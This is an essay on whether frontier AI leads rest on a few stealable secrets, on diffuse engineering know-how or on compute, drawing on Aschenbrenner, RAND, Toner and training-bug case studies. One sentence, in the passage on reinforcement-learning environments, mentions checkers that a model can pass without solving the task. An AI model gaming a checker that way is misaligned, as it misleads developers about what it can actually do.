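# Whether Frontier AI Leads Rest on a Few Stealable Secrets or on Diffuse Know-How

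## What makes up a lead in AI, and what could be stolen

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which write software, answer scientific questions and hold conversations. A few companies build them and keep much of their method secret. Governments worry that a rival company or a foreign state could take the lead by theft. Whether that is possible depends on what a lead in AI consists of, and people disagree about that. Some say it rests on a few technical ideas that would fit on a page. Others say it rests on engineering skill spread through a whole company, which cannot be stolen. Still others say the leaders mostly have more computing power, so a thief without chips would gain little from stolen methods.

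### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are the model weights. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, checks the output, and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. The resulting file of weights is the trained model, and anyone who has the file can run it.

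The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect data and clean it, removing duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, they then train the model on billions or trillions of examples so that it learns general patterns. Language models do this mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not well adapted to what users want.

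Post-training supplies that sense. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training takes less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, and less from making models bigger.

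*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a paper by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, names three main inputs to AI development: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Data is what the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, such as the design of the network and the procedure for training it. People are also an input, since somebody has to choose among many possible settings and work out why an expensive run has stalled. Much of the dispute is about how useful the algorithms would be elsewhere without those people.

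### Two ways to measure a lead

In late 2026, American companies lead in AI, but which one ranks first depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) has the same two models at the top of another broad index, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, puts Astra first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a ranking by user votes that had no Chinese model in its top 20, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

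A lead in AI is usually stated as the number of months a rival takes to match something the leader can already do. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score, which makes this lag easy to estimate. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in mid-July 2026 with a score of 157. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score in early March, so on this measure Moonshot trailed by a little over four months. Kimi K3's score is uncertain, however, and the lag would be under three months at the top of Epoch AI's range and seven months at the bottom.

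The choice of test can matter even more than the error bars. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its index to a newer set of tests in October, the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights, or has promised to) grew from 3 points to 12. Comparisons based on release dates also leave out anything a company has built but not released. And a lead measured in months doesn't show what caused it. Moonshot could have been four months behind because it lacked chips, ideas or experienced staff.

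Effective compute gets closer to causes. It starts from the compute-equivalent gain of a method, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a procedure for working it out. Train a model with an amount of compute C and without the new technique. Train another with the same C and with the technique, and record how well it performs. Then estimate C′, the compute that the old approach would need to reach that better performance. The gain is the ratio:

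compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If C′ is five times C, the technique has the same effect as a fivefold increase in compute. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods in use.

In a hypothetical example, Lab A has 10 times Lab B's compute and methods 3 times as efficient, so it has 10 × 3 = 30 times the effective compute. If Lab B stole all of Lab A's methods and used them perfectly, its effective compute would triple, and Lab A's advantage would drop from 30 times to 10 times. Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to split the lead between them is by logarithms. Log 30 is about 1.48, of which compute contributes 1.00 and methods 0.48, so methods make up about a third of this lead.

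Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have roughly tripled effective compute each year, while the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these increase effective compute about 15-fold a year. At that pace, Lab B in the same example would need about 15 months to reach Lab A's current level, and the perfect theft would save it about five of those months.

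Those figures are rough. The threefold rate is based on language models from 2012 to 2023. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, Lab B would be about seven months behind, and the theft would save it about two months. Stealing a given set of methods saves less time when methods are improving faster across the whole field.

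A gain like "3 times as efficient" also depends on the task and on the size of the training run. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute-equivalent gain at that task was above 3,900. On many other language tests there was no gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function f(C), where a new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For some methods f is constant, but for scale-dependent techniques it changes with the size of the training run, and the techniques that matter most here gain more in larger runs. So the 3 in the example holds for one size of run, and Lab B, with a tenth of the chips, might get less than 3 from the same stolen methods.

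### What a thief could take

Helen Toner runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026) lists the targets for theft as the finished model and the three inputs that go into it.

The finished model is a file of weights, probably several terabytes for a leading model, which makes it awkward but not impossible to smuggle out. A thief who gets it can use and modify the model without the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

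An algorithmic secret, which RAND calls an algorithmic insight, is a privately held technique or finding that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. These secrets include network designs, training recipes, research ideas and practical know-how. Many of them, as Toner points out, amount to a few sentences in an internal document or chat message, and researchers who change jobs often carry them to other companies in their heads.

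Training data ranges from trillions of words scraped off the internet to carefully written examples and collections of human ratings. Hardware secrets are mainly chip designs. A stolen design is of limited use unless someone can manufacture the chip, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs most of the factories that can make the most advanced chips.

A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anyone with a customer account can collect those outputs. Distillation mainly supplies training data. It can let a developer speed up or skip parts of the development process, but Toner says it cannot copy a whole model.

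Weights and algorithmic secrets get most of the attention, and they are useful to a thief in different ways. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they are a single model that newer ones will overtake. A stolen secret is useful only once someone trains a model with it, but it can then improve every later model as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences. A thief who learned the core of this method before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have used the method to make any language model much more usable, given the compute, data and engineers to train one. The two kinds of theft also overlap slightly, because someone who studies stolen weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

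Some knowledge may not be stealable because it is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down, and often cannot. The term goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell." The standard example is riding a bicycle, which a good rider can't explain well enough for a listener to get on and ride. Polanyi thought science also depended on tacit knowledge, such as inherited practice and prior judgment, along with stated results.

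An AI company's know-how, meaning the working skill of its teams, is partly tacit in this sense and partly recorded in code, tools and routines. The line between know-how and algorithmic secrets is blurry. Toner counts "nuggets of practical know-how" among the secrets, and RAND's definition of an insight includes design know-how, whether it takes one sentence or tens of thousands of lines of code. Much disagreement about how easily "the secrets" could leak arises because some people picture the one sentence and others picture the large body of code.

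### Three answers, and what each predicts

Go back to the two labs and suppose that Lab B gets hold of Lab A's internal documents and code, and nothing else.

If leads rest on a few ideas, Lab B should catch up on methods in about the time it takes to plan and finish one training run. Its results should jump without any new chips. A page of well-chosen notes should help it nearly as much as the full archive, and one researcher who shared those ideas could do Lab A as much damage as a team of hackers.

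If leads rest on diffuse know-how, the same theft should help Lab B much less. Its engineers would read the recipe, fail to reproduce Lab A's results, and spend a long time finding out why. Their methods might become 1.3 times as efficient (an invented number, for illustration), while Lab A's are 3 times as efficient. Hiring would help them more than theft, and hiring a whole team would help far more than hiring one outstanding researcher. By the time the stolen recipe worked, Lab A would be using a better one. Stolen weights would still run well, but Lab B would struggle to build a successor.

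If leads rest on compute, Lab B could absorb everything it stole and remain ten times behind. It would also have fewer chips for experiments to adapt stolen methods to its own systems. Stolen weights would give it a strong model, but it could run that model for fewer users. Over time, companies' ranking should follow their stocks of chips, with or without theft, and a company with plenty of chips and ordinary methods should overtake one with excellent methods and few chips.

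These answers can all be partly right, but they conflict on two separate questions. The first is whether compute matters more than methods, which depends on the size of each factor. If chips contribute a factor of 10 and methods a factor of 3, chips matter more, but methods would matter more if their factor were 30. The second is whether a few ideas matter more than know-how, which depends on what makes up the methods factor. Two people could agree that Lab A's methods contribute a factor of 3 and still disagree about whether that comes from two clever tricks or from two hundred small adjustments that no single employee could list.

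This makes real thefts hard to interpret. When a thief with few chips fails to catch up, either a lack of compute or a lack of know-how could explain the failure. A thief that has plenty of chips and lacks only the methods would be a much better test. If it advances quickly after the theft, a few ideas were probably what it lacked, and if it doesn't, it probably needed more than those ideas.

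## The argument that a few stolen ideas could erase a lead

The most detailed case that AI leads rest on stealable ideas comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. He forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can, might arrive by 2027. He was also raising money for an investment fund with the same thesis, which is a reason to read his more dramatic claims carefully. In a chapter on espionage, he argued that American labs were guarding knowledge of huge military value about as well as a startup guards ordinary office software, and that China would simply steal it.

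Reduced to its steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as more compute does. They improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year.
2. The leading labs used to publish their methods and have stopped, so new methods stay private unless someone leaks them.
3. If American labs keep these methods secret, the methods will come to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute.
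4. The key ideas are compact, and an insider could pass many of them on in a short conversation.
5. Only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, so the lab can vet and monitor them.

The first four premises imply that theft would be disastrous, and the fifth implies that it can be prevented. This is why Aschenbrenner wanted strict security immediately and thought it was worth slowing research by 10% to get it.

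### Where the factor of 10 to 100 comes from

Half an order of magnitude a year is a factor of about 3.2, which compounds to 10 in two years and 100 in four. So the third premise holds only if American labs are two to four years ahead on methods. Aschenbrenner did expect them to be years ahead by default. He derived the figure the same way when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him that month, starting from "a few years of lead." The factor of 10 to 100 is a guess about how long rivals would take to find the same methods, converted into compute.

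The yearly rate is plausible, since it is close to the threefold gain from better methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. That gain makes up about 40% of the growth in effective compute. But these figures describe the whole field, mostly over years when labs published what they found. Any lab can use a published method, so better methods could account for half of all AI progress and still explain almost none of the gap between two labs.

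The argument therefore depends heavily on the labs having stopped publishing their methods. Openly available models were fairly good in 2024, which Aschenbrenner attributed to earlier openness. For instance, anyone could read about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He expected a few American labs to pull far ahead once they kept their new methods secret.

Aschenbrenner used the same arithmetic to compare stolen secrets with chip export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and he guessed that this raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. A Chinese lab with a fixed budget would then get a third of the compute. If it stole methods three times as efficient as its own, its effective compute would return to what it would have had with no controls and no theft (⅓ × 3 = 1). Aschenbrenner thought American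 labs were already leaking secrets of that size, and so undoing a policy that cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars. The two effects cancel exactly only if the stolen methods give their full benefit in the thief's smaller training runs.

### Why he put secrets ahead of weights

Stolen weights go out of date, and Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that GPT-4's would do little for China without the recipe behind them. He expected weights to matter more once models could do AI research, because a country that stole them could run many copies and catch up from far behind. Security for weights takes years to build, so he wanted that work to start immediately too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who agreed with much of the chapter, objected in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) that even GPT-4's weights would be very useful for training and research, and worth a lot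 commercially if China dared to use them.

Aschenbrenner had another reason to worry about secrets first. Labs were running short of new human-written text to train on, a problem known as the data wall. Once they ran out, he thought, extra compute would stop producing better models, and labs would need a new approach, such as reinforcement learning in which a model learns from its own attempts. A rival without the new approach would be stuck however many chips it had, so the approach's compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value. He forecast that American labs would find the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months and promptly leak them to China.

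Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that Aschenbrenner had no solution to the data wall, only faith that researchers would find one. He was disputing the 2027 date rather than lab security, but his objection is relevant to theft because a lab can't leak a breakthrough it hasn't made. He also cited Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had said that the company's internal models were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. Her remark is evidence against a large hidden lead, though a lab could have had a valuable method that it hadn't yet built into a finished model.

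Aschenbrenner was right about the breakthrough. OpenAI soon released reasoning models, which learn from their own worked solutions, and other companies followed within months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a paper on its own version in January 2025. But China didn't need to spy to learn that the approach worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

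The 24 months ended in June 2026, when *Red Lines* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers whose systems had "formidable capabilities." This is close to the outcome Aschenbrenner feared, but it is also consistent with Chinese researchers having worked mostly from published papers and their own ideas. Toner had told senators in April that those researchers are genuinely innovative and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their progress came only from theft. So Aschenbrenner's forecast looks fairly good on Chinese capability but remains unproven on leaks.

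### Would the secret fit on a napkin?

Patel pressed hardest on the claim that the key ideas are compact. He asked why Chinese researchers find it so hard to work out the crucial method if it fits on a napkin. If the method depends on the intuition of someone like Alec Radford, a leading researcher on OpenAI's early GPT models, he argued, then it isn't in the code and a rival would do better to hire Radford. Patel also pointed out that export controls leave China with different chips, so its engineers would probably have to rewrite any code they stole.

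Aschenbrenner answered by dividing the knowledge into three layers: a basic approach that is quick to explain, many details that matter, and the large-scale engineering that makes a big training run work. He agreed that the engineering was more like tacit knowledge, but he called it "engineering schlep," meaning tedious work, and was sure China would manage it. Patel asked why China could figure out the engineering but not the new reinforcement learning method. Aschenbrenner said, "I don't know," and turned to a story from the Second World War.

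In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how well graphite would work in a nuclear reactor and, under heavy pressure from his colleague Leo Szilard, kept the result secret. A German physicist then got the same measurement wrong, and Germany's bomb project chose heavy water, which turned out to be a dead end. On this account, keeping one measurement secret set a rival back enormously. Patel thought it was more usual for several people to reach the obvious next step at about the same time, as happened with the light bulb. Aschenbrenner didn't rule this out, but replied that a gap of two years, or even six months, would matter enormously once AI had begun to speed up its own development.

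The main disagreement is roughly over whether good ideas or engineering skill are harder to get. Aschenbrenner thinks good ideas are scarce and any capable country can build up the engineering skill. People who think leads rest on know-how believe nearly the opposite.

His fourth and fifth premises are also in tension. He says that only dozens of people need the implementation details of a breakthrough, but allows that more people need to know the basic idea. If the basic idea is the valuable part, too many people know it for a lab to guard it that closely. A lab has a better chance of guarding the details, but if they are the valuable part, a thief gets much less from an overheard conversation.

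### The comparison with trading firms

Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to predict small price movements, as evidence that a compact secret can be both valuable and safe. Several people told him they could tell a competitor enough in an hour to wipe out their firm's advantage. Yet firms like Jane Street keep their secrets and remain profitable.

Because the profit from a trading idea is limited, the idea loses its value when others copy it. Suppose a firm can predict that a share selling for $100 today will sell for $100.10 tomorrow. It buys shares, which pushes the price up a little. If three competitors learn to make the same prediction, they buy too, and the price reaches $100.10 almost at once, leaving no profit for anyone.

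A training method, by contrast, still works for its owner after it is stolen. If Lab B steals a method that triples training efficiency, Lab A still gets the same tripling, and its models get no worse. Lab A loses that part of its advantage over Lab B, and it may lose customers. This may be bad enough for Aschenbrenner's purposes, since he cares mostly about who is ahead. But if Lab A also has more chips, it keeps some of its advantage, as in the earlier example, where it was still ten times ahead after a perfect theft.

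The value of a leaked secret also depends on who receives it. A competing trading firm already has the capital, market data, fast computers and skilled staff to use one. The comparison with trading firms therefore fits a leak from one frontier lab to another much better than a leak to a company with few chips and little experience.

Trading firms also protect their secrets partly through gardening leave, a period, usually paid, when someone who has left a firm may not work for a competitor. By the time it ends, some of what the person knows is out of date. Gappy Paleologo, a quantitative analyst, says in the podcast episode *Re-run: Gappy Paleologo* that he spent 15 months on gardening leave after Citadel and a year after Hudson River Trading. The practice might suit AI labs as well. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve about fourfold in 15 months, and much of what a departing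 researcher knew is out of date. But gardening leave wouldn't stop a hacker, or a spy who stays in the job.

### Who else holds the view

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*) that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that spies might already be succeeding in stealing them. He didn't explain what the $100 million measures. If it is a saving on training costs, each secret could be modest. A method that cuts the cost of a training run from $1 billion to $900 million is worth $100 million, but its compute-equivalent gain is only 1.11. It would take about 22 such methods, with their gains multiplied together, to give a tenfold advantage, so a thief would need nearly all of them, even if each were only a few lines long.

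Espionage was also third on Amodei's list of security proposals. Export controls came first, and he called them the most important national security policy in any area. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks methods are improving fast, and he estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he concludes that keeping chips from China matters more when each chip can do more. He also described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the top American labs. If that's right, China can develop at least some of these methods without stealing them.

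Toner agrees that a secret can be a single sentence, but she reports that people in the field generally consider weights the most important thing to protect. In *Security*, a talk on defending data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that secrets can be "just a couple lines of code" and are much harder to secure than weights. None of these speakers named a secret. Amodei runs a frontier lab and presumably had real examples in mind, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

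*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a lab protects its secrets. The paper supplements AI 2027, a group of forecasters' scenario for how AI might develop over the next few years. Dean ranks a lab's information from the past month by usefulness and takes the top 10 kilobytes of plain text, about 1,700 words. He counts the lab as secure against a given attacker if it has a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of that text. A set of model weights is about 2 terabytes. Dean calls this around a million times larger, but by his own figures it is two billion times larger than 1 kilobyte. He assumes that a few pages hold what a thief would most want, so his measure can't be evidence for that claim.

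Dean is less hopeful than Aschenbrenner that a lab can limit its secrets to a few people. He estimated that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had broad access to them, rising to about 2,000 in 2026, and he assumed that roughly 0.5% of such people were passing information to the other side. If each person carries that risk independently, a group of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one leaker, and a group of 50 has a 22% chance. The risk of a leak therefore depends heavily on whether a lab can limit access to dozens of people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that engineers and other staff need wide access to many techniques before a company can use them in practice. Dean expected the number of people with broad access to fall to between 100 and 200 in 2027, but only because AI would by then be doing much of the research.

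His scenario also gives secrets a smaller role than one might expect. Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important insights from an American lab. Yet the Chinese labs in the scenario stay about six months behind until early 2027, when a theft of weights narrows the gap.

### Which premises evidence can test

Researchers can measure the pace of algorithmic progress, and the estimates so far roughly support Aschenbrenner. They can also check whether labs publish less than they used to by comparing the technical papers for older and newer models. The factor of 10 to 100 is harder to test because labs keep the relevant figures private, but researchers can estimate how much of the difference between models remains after accounting for compute, and can time how long rivals take to match a new technique. They can judge compactness only in hindsight, by seeing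 how much outsiders needed beyond the basic idea to make a method work once it became public. The claim that only dozens of people need the details is the hardest to check from outside, since only the labs know who has access to what and how well the work would go if fewer people did.

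## What a lab knows that does not fit in a few sentences

People who do the engineering behind large training runs, which Aschenbrenner called "schlep", tend to describe it as most of the job. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pretraining for Google's Gemini 3, said in an interview that his team is "really building a system" around the neural network. By his estimate in TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, 150 to 200 people work on pretraining day to day. Asked at a talk what was new in Gemini 3, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said its innovations came from many small ideas stacked together, according to notes an attendee published under the name gdymind. In a discussion quoted in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, a member of the OpenAI team behind that model expected researchers to keep stacking gains in how much a model learns from its data, "10% here, 20% there".

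The strongest version of the know-how argument is that a frontier lab's advantage consists of many modest gains, and that no employee understands all of them. The gains interact, so a method that helps in one lab's system may do nothing in another's or make it worse. Combining them also causes faults that are hard to notice, and bigger training runs cause new ones. On this view, a thief therefore needs people who can tell whether a stolen method is working and find out why when it isn't.

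Small gains alone don't make a lead hard to steal. Twelve gains of 10% multiply to a factor of about 3.1, and someone could describe all twelve methods on a page or two. But how much a thief benefits depends on how well they can implement the methods. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a thief gets eight of the twelve to work but introduces a bug that wastes 30% of the compute. The total gain is then 1.1⁸ × 0.7, or about 1.5, which is about half the gain from using all twelve correctly.

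The Google and OpenAI researchers' accounts of how they build models are good evidence that frontier models take many people and many small improvements. The researchers were not discussing espionage, so their accounts are only indirect evidence about what a thief could do with the notes.

### What goes into one training run

The table lists the main kinds of knowledge behind a run. The last column is a rough judgment, since labs differ in how much they write down.

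| Knowledge | Where a lab keeps it | What could pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Core idea | Researchers' heads, chat messages, design documents | A conversation |
| Recipe and settings | Configuration files and internal reports | A document of a few pages |
| Data selection | Filtering code, lists of sources and proportions | A document, though the data itself needs bulk copying |
| Infrastructure code | Code repositories | A copy of the code, plus engineers to adapt it |
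| Reinforcement-learning environments | Task collections and checking code | A copy, plus test results showing which ones help |
| Fault diagnosis | Engineers' experience, monitoring tools, incident logs | A document for known faults, a working team for new ones |
| Records of what failed | Experiment logs, saved models, people's memories | A document if someone kept one, otherwise a conversation |
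| Judgment about the next experiment | Senior researchers and the habits of their teams | Mostly a working team |

The list of settings used to train a large model can be short. Marin, an open project that publishes its code, data and working notes, trained a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Its main training settings fit in eleven rows of a table, and its list of pretraining data fits in nine.

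But a recipe that works for one developer can be wrong for another. Hugging Face, which hosts and builds open models, describes in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) how it trained a small language model called SmolLM3. Aryabumi and colleagues had recommended in 2024 that a quarter of the training data be code. When Hugging Face tried this, the model got significantly worse on English tests, so the team cut the share to 10%. Scientific papers can also make small models worse, even though they sound like ideal training material. The team settled such questions by training on different mixtures of 50 or 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and comparing the results.

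Nathan Lambert, who helped build open models at the non-profit lab Ai2, puts data work near the centre of AI progress. In October 2026 remarks collected in Buteau's *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, he described buying data in bulk and then finding out what works, with some failures. Reinforcement-learning environments probably need to be sorted the same way. An environment is a set of tasks with an automatic checker, such as programming problems with tests that the model's code has to pass. A thief can easily copy the files, but it takes experiments to learn which tasks improve the model and which checkers it can pass without solving the task.

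Using the environments also takes some care. One program usually generates the model's answers while another updates the weights, and the two may round numbers slightly differently. A customer would never notice, but the mismatch can make training worse, an unnamed practitioner told Dwarkesh Patel for his *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*.

Much infrastructure code is already public. Hugging Face lists one widely used training framework with about 269,000 lines of code and a newer one with only 9,000. But even a lab's own code may not work for a much larger training run. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that his team could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software as GPT-4, partly because GPT-4.5 needed more chips than one cluster could supply. Moving a run to different chips sometimes takes little work. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025),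 the Marin team moved its run to an older generation of Google chips after one slight adjustment. Moving stolen code from American chips to Chinese ones would be harder.

Judgment is the least likely of these to be in a file. Borgeaud says that a team can handle only so much complexity, so it often rejects the best-performing version of an idea for a simpler one that leaves room for later improvements. Someone reading the finished code would see the simple version without learning why the team chose it. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, describes managing "yolo runs" as a coveted skill. These runs are bets on choices that experiments haven't yet supported. New researchers probably learn judgment mostly by working beside people who have it, as laboratories in the 1970s learned to build a new kind of laser from people who had already built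 one.

### How one bug cost Hugging Face a trillion tokens

Lewis Tunstall, who works on training at Hugging Face, says most of the decisions that mattered never appear in the final paper. His lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* mentions one bug, and the company's playbook describes it in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 Nvidia H100 chips and planned to train it on 11 trillion tokens. Within hours of starting, training slowed sharply because the storage system kept moving data off its fast disks. The team moved the data, found a second slowdown in the code that fed it to the chips, and replaced that code. The new code read long files straight through, which made the training loss (the model's prediction error) noisier, so the team reshuffled the data and started again.

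For two days training looked normal, with the loss falling and test scores rising. But at around 1 trillion tokens, the new 3-billion-parameter model was doing worse than the company's older model had at the same stage, even though the older one had only 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on worse data.

The cause was an error in setting the model's initial weights. These are random numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. The new model was too large to train on one chip, so the software split each layer between two, a method called tensor parallelism. Hugging Face had given both chips the same seed, so the two halves started with correlated weights instead of independent ones. The model could still learn, but less efficiently.

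The team had tested its 3-billion-parameter design before the launch, but every test had used the same split, so it had no run without the split for comparison. It then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice, once with the split and once without, and the split version was clearly worse. Within a day of noticing the poor scores, the team had found the bug and fixed it by adding each chip's number to the seed.

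The team then restarted from the beginning. It expected that carrying on would produce a model about as good as its old one for almost twice the training cost. The team had lost two days on 384 chips, or about 18,000 chip-hours, which was 9% of the planned training. At an assumed $2 to $3 per chip-hour, this cost roughly $37,000 to $55,000. The same share of a $100 million run would be $9 million.

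This bug doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. The lesson, "use a different seed on each chip," is as compact as any of Amodei's secrets, and a thief who copied the corrected code would benefit without knowing there had been a bug. But the lesson is useless to anyone who hasn't made the same mistake. The team saved the run because it distrusted a normal-looking loss curve, had kept test results from its previous model, and had already checked nearly everything else.

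Marin's main problem differed in that the fix was already public. During the summer of 2025, its loss kept jumping suddenly. Marin's log of the episode records that some outsiders told the team the run was doomed, while others thought it was probably fine. The team limited the size of the updates, skipped suspicious ones and tried another training algorithm, but none of this worked for long. The team finally added QK-Norm, which rescales some of the numbers inside the model's attention mechanism. Raschka's *QK-Norm* calls it a relatively negligible-looking change. The jumps disappeared, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

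Other developers, including Ai2's Olmo team, had already reported that QK-Norm helps with this problem. The Marin team had considered using it from the start but decided against it because a smaller model and a trial run of a larger one had both been stable without it. So the team already knew about QK-Norm but didn't know that this run would need it.

Later the team threw away a final stage of training, 1.07 trillion tokens long, because it had shuffled the data badly and accidentally trained on the questions from a maths test. The model then did much worse on that test, because the leaked questions used a different format. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the discarded stage used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly eleven times the compute Hugging Face lost.

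Frontier labs have similar problems. During the GPT-4.5 run, a rare fault in a standard function for adding numbers caused silent errors that took extensive debugging, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Early performance was so poor that the run was expected to take around two years, until the team resolved a few of the problems. Team members also said that about half of the signs that looked really bad turned out to be harmless, so knowing which warnings to ignore can matter as much as knowing how to fix a fault.

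### RAND's way of sorting insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer a more systematic way to compare these kinds of knowledge. They call an algorithmic secret an "algorithmic insight" and require that it materially improve an AI system. They exclude weights, raw data, chips and general knowledge that is already public. They group insights by stage of development. Some, such as a network design or a way of cleaning data, improve pretraining. Others improve a model after pretraining, and a last group makes the finished model cheaper to run or gets better answers out of it.

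RAND lists four properties that affect how hard an insight is to guard. Complexity is how much information it takes to convey the insight, and simple insights are harder to guard because one person can memorise them. Access is how many employees need the insight for their work. Medium is where it exists, such as in code, slides, model weights or someone's head. Observability is how much of it outsiders can work out from the product.

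Two more properties affect an insight's value to a thief. Transferability is how well it works with other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage, which depends on how soon something better replaces it or someone else discovers it.

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, would have been very hard to keep secret. Its central idea fits in one sentence. The model lets each word in a passage draw directly on the others instead of processing them in order. Everyone working on the model's design would have needed to know this, and it would have been in the code and visible in the layout of any stolen weights. Outsiders might have inferred part of it from the model's outputs and speed. The idea was also worth stealing, because it works for images and sound as well as text, and Gemini 3 still used it eight years later. Because Google published it,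 no one knows how long a rival would have taken to find it independently.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes longer to explain. In the usual version, people choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method still fits in a paragraph, but good results depend on the instructions to the raters, the quality of their work and the settings that keep training stable. The raters would also know part of the method. Users could see that the model followed instructions better but couldn't easily see why. The method transfers well because it works on almost any language model. It has kept some of its value over time, since developers still use it, but they also have simpler alternatives that don't need the second model.

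Given these properties, the transformer was easier to leak than human feedback and probably more valuable. This fits RAND's conclusion that an insight's strategic value does not appear to be strongly correlated with how easy it is to defend. Participants in RAND's workshop said something like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

RAND's conclusion rests on examples and the opinions of 20 experts, not on a correlation calculated from a scored sample of insights. The party example also benefits from hindsight, because in 2017 an eavesdropper would have heard one promising idea among many. To act on it, a rival would have needed to know that it would keep working in much larger models. Establishing that took years of experiments, but an insider could share the result in one short sentence, as easily as the idea itself.

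### Whether know-how can be written down, hired or rebuilt

People who think know-how gives little protection can point to the playbooks. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face's earlier *Ultra-Scale Playbook* draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips and runs to nearly 100 pages. A reader can get through it in a few days. Lessons from very expensive experiments can be easy to pass on, and a thief who stole a lab's records of failed experiments would not have to repeat them.

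A developer can also benefit from another lab's experiments without reading about them, by starting from a design or stolen code that reflects their results. Hugging Face notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from the published design of DeepSeek-V3, and that Alibaba's first Qwen models started from Meta's Llama. Each design reflected many earlier experiments, including some whose details never became public.

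A rival can also hire people who already have the skill, or rebuild it once the approach is known. Ai2 spent about four months on Tülu 3, a post-training project with more than 20 authors, and evaluated around 1,000 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), including hundreds from its own experiments. Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could now apply the same approach. He estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Hugging Face thinks two or three people could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3, given enough compute, and after the GPT-4.5 project, OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. AI tools are reducing the work further. In a 2026 essay for *Interconnects*, Lambert wrote that AI research is becoming much easier in many ways.

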